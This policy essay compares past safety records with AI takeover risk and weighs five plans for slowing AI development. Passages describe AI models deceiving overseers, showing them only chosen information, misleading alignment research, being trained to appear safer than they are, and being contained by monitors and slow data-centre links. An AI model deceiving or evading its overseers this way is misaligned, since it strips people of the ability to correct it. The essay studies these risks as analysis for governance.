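| Redundancy | Radar did not confirm the satellite warning in 1983 | One AI might write, run and check several safeguards |
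| Slow tempo | Smallpox takes about 12 days to cause illness | AI agents act in seconds and can copy themselves |
| Repeated learning | Airlines halved the risk of death about every nine years | The transition may be shorter than that, and nobody can investigate after a takeover |
| Human veto | Petrov distrusted the warning | People may see only what the AI chooses to show them |
| Luck | The bomber missed the base at Thule | A capable AI could keep trying until its luck was good |

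Aircraft inspectors and smallpox vaccinators dealt with hazards that could not deliberately evade them. A capable AI with bad goals could study its overseers in order to evade them. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is a partial precedent. It made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Its programmers had designed the deception in advance, whereas an AI might invent new deceptions as its overseers changed their methods.

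For this reason, some people think conquests are better precedents than accidents. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. The empire had millions of people and an elaborate administration, but it depended heavily on one ruler and had just been through a civil war. In 1644, a Ming general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat a rebellion, and they stayed to rule China for more than 250 years. Similarly, a government in a crisis might give an AI emergency powers and be unable to take them back.

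These examples show that an intelligent opponent can turn an institution's own structure against it. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of successful conquests leaves out the invaders who lost, such as the Italian army that Ethiopia defeated at Adwa in 1896. This bias is the opposite of the one in a record of survival, which leaves out the institutions that failed. Pizarro also benefited from European diseases and local allies.

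### Overseers who can't follow

Institutions might lose several protections at once even if the AI had no bad intentions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that existing theories of government assume, without having needed to say so, that rulers and the people they rule think in roughly comparable ways. A citizen may not be able to do a central banker's job, but can still follow an explanation of it.

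Governments hold central banks to account by making them publish their reasoning, questioning their leaders, and replacing those leaders if they do badly. One of these checks can fail while the others still work. If a bank is secretive, for example, lawmakers can still see that prices have doubled and replace the person in charge.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with limited legal powers, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. People might not understand its reasons, so publishing them would help little. They would also struggle to question it and wouldn't know when to replace it. All three checks depend on people's ability to judge its performance, so they would weaken together, which gives safety plans another example of a shared cause that can defeat several safeguards at once.

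Rost considers the objection that the result is built in, since a system too advanced to understand will always fail standards that require understanding. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, so not everything fails them. This is only a partial answer, because none of those institutions is beyond human understanding.

People can also check some work they could never have done themselves. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, even if no human could have found the proof. Institutions could therefore keep control for longer if they gave AI mainly tasks with checkable results. An AI's advice on a war or a new constitution would be much harder to check, because nobody can easily tell what would have happened otherwise.

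Rost's example has a single superintelligence, but he suggests that several with different aims might check one another. That would remove the single point of failure, though people would still have to decide which of them to believe.

### Defenders with capable AI

The main reply to these worries is that the overseers will have AI too. Karnofsky thinks danger is likely by default, but finds it plausible that trustworthy AIs would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before attackers can. Defenders can also examine the internals of a model they suspect, and AI can make deception easier to detect as well as easier to carry out.

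Better AI can leave people safer even when it helps both attackers and defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its owner finds and fixes 90% of them, and an attacker independently finds 10% of the original 100. The attacker then has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the owner missed. If better AI lets the owner fix 99% and the attacker find 50%, that chance falls to 39%. This is still far too high if one flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe.

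The reply depends on whether the defenders can trust their own AI. A model is a poor guard against copies of itself, so they would be safer using models from different developers, or older and weaker models that they understand better.

Defenders also have to put their AI to use in time. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give society time to adjust, but it slows defenders as well. A hospital or power company that takes years to trust a new system will take years to install an AI that protects it, while an attacker can act without waiting for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI sooner, but that would speed up adoption in some places where caution has so far limited the damage from mistakes.

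## Plans for the transition and the errors they allow

Defenders who are slow to adopt AI need someone to delay AI that could overwhelm them. Most proposals for gaining time resemble one of five plans: a worldwide halt, a joint slowdown by the United States and China, American legislation combined with talks, threats to sabotage rival projects, and a leading developer using its lead for safety research. A mistake that does little harm to one plan can ruin another.

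### Political will

A plan that depends on a treaty can't work if governments won't sign one, so in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorted plans by how much political will they require and labelled them A to D. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, in which AI Futures Project recommends its own Plan A and compares it with Plans B, C, D and S. Mowshowitz summarizes these plans in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

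- Plan S: countries shut down dangerous AI development.
- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down together.
- Plan B: the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time.
- Plan C: the leader "burns the lead", slowing down only as far as its distance from rivals allows.
- Plan D: everyone races.

Plan S needs nearly every government, Plan A needs two, Plan B needs one, and a single company could carry out Plan C. Plan D needs no agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly following it. Amodei's proposals fall between Plans A and C, since they require an act of Congress but don't depend on China's consent.

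Political will can also change within months, for example after a frightening accident, so a plan tolerates more error if people can carry out part of it now and strengthen it later. Greenblatt argues that Plan A has this advantage because inspections and open research would help even if the rest of the deal were done badly.

### A worldwide halt

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed version of Plan S. Scher and colleagues want a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and other powerful states could join later. The treaty would limit training runs based on the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

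| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

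The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without that ban, if methods became three times as efficient every year, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now could achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

The coalition would enforce the rules first with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort by disrupting a forbidden project. The coalition would need to reach every capable country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

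The plan's great strength is that alignment researchers could fail any number of times without causing a catastrophe, because nobody would be running a system capable of causing one. It can tolerate much less defection, since one hidden project with a training method that needs much less compute could defeat it. The draft also acknowledges that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective than it would be today.

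Scher and colleagues also admit that a halt would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. People who don't fear misaligned AI might still support a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a dangerous arms race. The draft includes a version that countries could introduce in stages, so if negotiations failed, they might still have a record of where the chips are.

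### A verified slowdown to 2040

Plan A would let AI keep improving, but slowly and in the open. According to AI Futures Project, the deal in the scenario delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. The main steps are as follows.

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips together. Factories sell only to licensed customers, and each country sends auditors.
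2. The two governments trace nearly all existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
3. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders.
4. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and set it to work on alignment under heavy guard.
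6. Around 2040, if they are confident that alignment has succeeded, they give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy. AI systems then develop superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains why step 5 doesn't require perfect alignment. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. These precautions could contain a human-level AI but not a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at human level.

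Going too slowly would also be dangerous, because a deal is more likely to collapse the longer it has to last. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Training also gets cheaper over time, so a forbidden project would become easier to hide.

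The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the other 1.5%. That estimate depends on the deal slowing algorithmic progress. If training methods kept tripling in efficiency every year, after four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the chips could at the start.

Publishing all research could make this worse, because a covert project could use everyone else's discoveries. AI Futures Project thinks publication also discourages companies from looking for such discoveries, since they would have to share them with rivals. That is plausible for companies that want profits, but a government with a secret military project would still want to read the results.

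Nate Soares expects the plan to fail at step 5. He thinks people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and that people would ignore evidence that they should stop. But he sees some chance that the work would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. They would have to switch before the last step, when people hand over powers they may never get back.

If the deal collapsed, the two countries could suddenly turn large numbers of chips to AI research. AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder", and its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's data centres. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes doubts that Canadians would accept Chinese data centres put on their soil so that America could easily attack them.

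The threat might prevent a sudden race, but carrying it out could be very expensive, because by the mid-2030s the economy in the scenario depends on those data centres and citizens receive a large income from them. If a government hesitated for a few months, its rival might use the time to race ahead.

### Pacing in the United States

Amodei wants to start with one country. He argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could now use extra time well. In November, he outlined a federal law with five parts.

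1. Risk assessments: companies assess the dangers each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they publish serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to admit them, as Anthropic already does.
4. A speed limit: Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models becomes compulsory, and a government agency can lengthen it.
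5. Pacing: the government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security catch up.

Two further conditions that Mowshowitz quotes are that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company obeying the federal law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he would keep the limits on chip exports.

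This is politically easier than a treaty, and the government could reverse its mistakes. If it slowed companies too much, it could shorten the waiting period or raise a threshold. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

The plan depends on finishing the safety work before China catches up. If China caught up first, the American government could let its companies speed up again, but AI would be more dangerous by then. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is useful, but it wouldn't stop anyone else.

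### Deterrence by sabotage

The next plan doesn't need an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. It might secretly corrupt a training run, then bomb the data centre if that failed. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

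The threat of attack could make a deal more attractive, since a country that can't win the race loses less by giving it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the situation more stable by stating what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. This differs from Plan B, in which one country uses sabotage to stay ahead.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds, so spies would have to judge how close the project was. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a secret bid for superintelligence in a given year, and that spies would detect 80% of such bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that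 posed no such threat.

If the government waited for stronger evidence, it might act too late, especially if an intelligence explosion took only months. Deterrence might therefore prevent an obvious race but not a well-hidden one. It also does little to stop a company that drifts towards dangerous AI without doing anything dramatic enough to provoke an attack.

### Spending a lead on safety research

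In Plan C, a developer gets ahead of its rivals, builds AI that can do research, and then puts most of that AI to work on alignment until the rivals get close. The plan doesn't require any government's agreement, but the developer needs a long enough lead, good enough security to keep it, and the willingness to stop improving its models while it is ahead.

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about 4 to 8 months ahead of China, and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped and left China no new models to imitate. According to Anthropic, the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted now against chip smuggling and the copying of American models. If safe development took an extra six months, that lead would leave 6 to 18 months of slack. If it took an extra three years, the lead would be one to two years too short.

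AI might make up the difference by speeding up the safety work. Suppose alignment would take people three years, and AI could do two thirds of the work ten times as fast. The AI's share would take 2.4 months and people's share 12 months, so the job would take a little over 14 months, which fits within a two-year lead but not a one-year lead.

The plan can fail without anyone noticing. An AI doing alignment research might have a subtle flaw, or might deliberately mislead its developer, and so produce a convincing alignment method that didn't work. The developer would then use the method on a far more powerful system. A company that found such a flaw in time could stop or ask its government for help, but if a rival were a few months behind, the company would be under heavy pressure to accept the method anyway.

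AI Futures Project also objects that even if the developer succeeded, a handful of people could control the world's only superintelligent AI for some months. Some of the options it offered them would amount to taking over.

### The dispute of December 2026

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and a deal with China. Their policies still overlap a good deal. Lifland supports the risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, and agrees that the government should be able to block a model, but would like a longer waiting period.

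Lifland and Amodei disagree most about what to do first. Lifland wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed and try to slow China down. Amodei thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

An example from the AI Futures Project shows what the two sides might mean by an acceptable risk. It assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and estimates that good American regulation could reduce this to around 40% without the US losing its lead. The 40% would come from three companies each running a risk of about 1% a month for about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

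A 40% risk is not very small, but that result depends heavily on the starting figure of 75%. If the same rules reduced a 10% risk in the same proportion, about 5% would remain. Part of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI would be without any slowdown, and neither side has a reliable way to measure that. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good management can make AI safe. The 75% is equally unproven, since AI Futures Project offers it only as an example.

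### Compute caps or safety evidence

The technical side of the dispute is about what should trigger a slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says developers need progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold AI back when necessary. Amodei's capability thresholds depend mostly on judging risk, while a cap on research compute holds AI back even if nobody can judge the risk well.

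Under a threshold rule, a company that wants to use a more capable model has to present a safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the model is safe enough. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to stop until it fixes the problem. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives several reasons to expect problems with this approach.

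One problem is that the rule may take effect too late, because it leaves little room for error. A thief could steal a dangerous model, or the instructions for building one, before the company asked permission to use it. Rivals also have little reason to trust a promise to stop later.

Westover's other main reason is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. They might favour one company over another, endorse a dangerous project, or hold up safe models for too long.

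Larsen and Dean's compute cap is a simpler plan that would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. In their illustration, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

The auditor would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is hard because many projects contribute to both. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project avoids much of this problem by making companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used compute assigned to safety work to improve its models would pay for the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data, because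 otherwise they could disguise research as customer service.

A cap on the share of compute a company can devote to capability research allows more research as the company's compute grows. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it after two years is almost as much as the company's entire compute at the start. A company that devoted 64% of its compute to capability research before a 15% cap would be back to the same amount of research compute after about 19 months. Westover suggests fixing the limit at, for example, 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026, which would stop it from growing.

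A fixed share also gains most of its extra time early, when a month is less valuable. A cap treats careful and careless companies alike, whereas a safety case gives a company a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a design that people can monitor more easily. For these reasons, AI Futures Project wrote in August that a well-run system of risk assessments would be better than a cap. Westover argues that nobody can run such a system well yet.

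A mistake by auditors could also do more harm with safety cases than with a cap on research compute. If a company secretly uses 20% of its compute for research under a 15% cap, it uses a third more than allowed. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, this would make software progress about 14% faster if research labour stayed the same. But if auditors approve a single bad safety case, the company could release a model that takes over. This is a strong reason to start with a cap and add safety cases as auditors learn to judge them.

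Gan asks where the compute for safety research should come from. In his economic model, taking it from customers, mostly at the start, reduces the chance of catastrophe to within one percentage point of the chance under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. This result depends on a fixed limit on how much service customers lose and on how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge. Larsen and Dean would give most of the freed compute to customers, but if Gan's result is roughly right, a cap would achieve more if safety research received a larger share of that compute.

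### The benefits lost by delay

Every plan that delays superintelligence also delays any good it would do. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes this argument, comparing building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would let them live for 1,400 years, roughly their life expectancy if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then lengthen their lives on average even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

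That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A short delay is much easier to justify. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. The table shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, assuming that everyone who lived to see a safe superintelligence gained equally and the death rate stayed constant.

| Length of delay | People who die waiting | If the risk starts at 20%, it must fall below | If the risk starts at 75%, it must fall below |
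|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 19.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 years | 7% | 14% | 73% |
| 30 years | 20% | Not worthwhile even at 0% | 69% |

A year's delay is clearly worthwhile if researchers use it even moderately well. On these terms, a 30-year halt is worthwhile only if the danger is great to begin with, as MIRI believes. Plan A's ten-year delay loses less than its length suggests, because in that scenario AI at the level of the best human experts is already curing diseases in the 2030s.

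In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full use, when a little extra time improves safety the most. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His calculation deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. Counting future generations makes a long delay much more attractive, because extinction would prevent all of them from living and a delay of a few decades would not.

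### Pauses that end badly

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop AI development and then resume in a worse position. The worst version would be a pause that ended suddenly after years of chip production. Suppose an agreement holds AI research at its original level of compute for five years while the world's stock of chips doubles every year. If the agreement then collapsed, researchers could immediately have 32 times as much compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress would be about five times as fast with the same research labour. If the chips also ran 32 times as many AI researchers, progress would be about 32 times as fast, and a year of progress would take about 11 days.

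Governments can reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well as research, or by ending the pause gradually. Both are easier to arrange before anyone wants to leave the agreement.

Others worry that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become a long AI winter. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks this is unlikely, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. Grace also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

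The fears of an AI winter and of stockpiled chips are partly incompatible. If investors gave up on AI, factories would make fewer chips, leaving fewer available for a sudden race. Continued chip production at full speed would mean that the industry was not really in a winter.

A company that pauses alone could also limit its losses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead but keep its staff. The hard part is deciding when the attempt has failed, because rivals may give vague answers or take months to decide.

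### Concentrated power

Plans to slow AI down give someone the authority to do it, and that authority could become permanent. A worldwide halt gives the most power to an international council, and any such body brings a risk of tyranny. Plan A spreads advanced AI among dozens of companies and keeps the two main powers dependent on each other. But a commenter on its announcement argues that a government convinced of the danger would probably take over the AI companies, which remain privately owned in the scenario.

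A domestic law is easier to abuse if officials can approve or reject models case by case. A government could use safety cases to punish a company it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. A compute cap gives officials less discretion because the same percentage applies to everyone and an auditor can count the chips. Plan C doesn't give the state this power, but it may leave one company with far more power.

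### The five plans compared

| Plan | What must go right | What single failure breaks it | Fallback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China agree and stop everyone else | A cheap training method works on hidden chips | Sanctions, then attacks on the hidden project | Decades without more capable AI |
| AI 2040's Plan A | The two countries keep the deal, and guarded AIs do honest alignment research | People trust a wrong answer and hand over power | Switch to a halt, or destroy the chips if the deal collapses | Superintelligence arrives ten years later, and all AI research is public |
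| Amodei's pacing | Congress acts, and safety work takes no longer than the American lead | China catches up or steals a leading model | Speed up again, or stop if safe AI seems impossible | A smaller lead and less revenue |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each country finds dangerous projects in time and can damage them | Spies miss a project, or a false alarm starts a war | More severe attacks, or negotiation | A constant risk of war |
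| Spending a lead | A careful developer is far enough ahead and stops in time | AI researchers produce a convincing method that doesn't work | Ask the government for more time | A few people gain enormous power |

The halt and the deterrence plan can tolerate slow progress on alignment, but neither can tolerate an undetected AI project. Plan C depends little on other countries but heavily on alignment research. Plan A has more ways to recover than the others, but also more parts that can fail.

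Readers should compare the plans cautiously, because some are much more detailed than others. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, points out that nobody has publicly tested the rival plans as detailed scenarios in nearly as much depth as Plan A. A short proposal can look safer than a long one simply because it does not yet describe what could go wrong.

### Steps that help under every plan

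Some preparations are worthwhile whichever plan governments choose. For example, companies could start publishing audited figures on how they use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs this, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules. Even in a race, governments could use the figures to see how much effort companies were putting into safety.

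Governments could record where new chips go and start developing the hardware that inspectors would need. AI Futures Project recommends that companies practise now by spending 5 to 20% of their compute on published safety research. It also recommends choosing auditors in advance and agreeing on what they may see.

Better methods for judging risk would make thresholds more reliable, help a developer with a lead decide when to stop, and help governments decide when to end a halt. Companies could help by sharing details of their safety incidents, including whether they had trained a model to appear safer than it was.

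Protecting finished models from theft helps under all five plans. But deterrence and Plan A's compute destruction both work only if a rival can still damage a data centre, so a government that relied on either would have to protect its models from theft while leaving its data centres open to attack.
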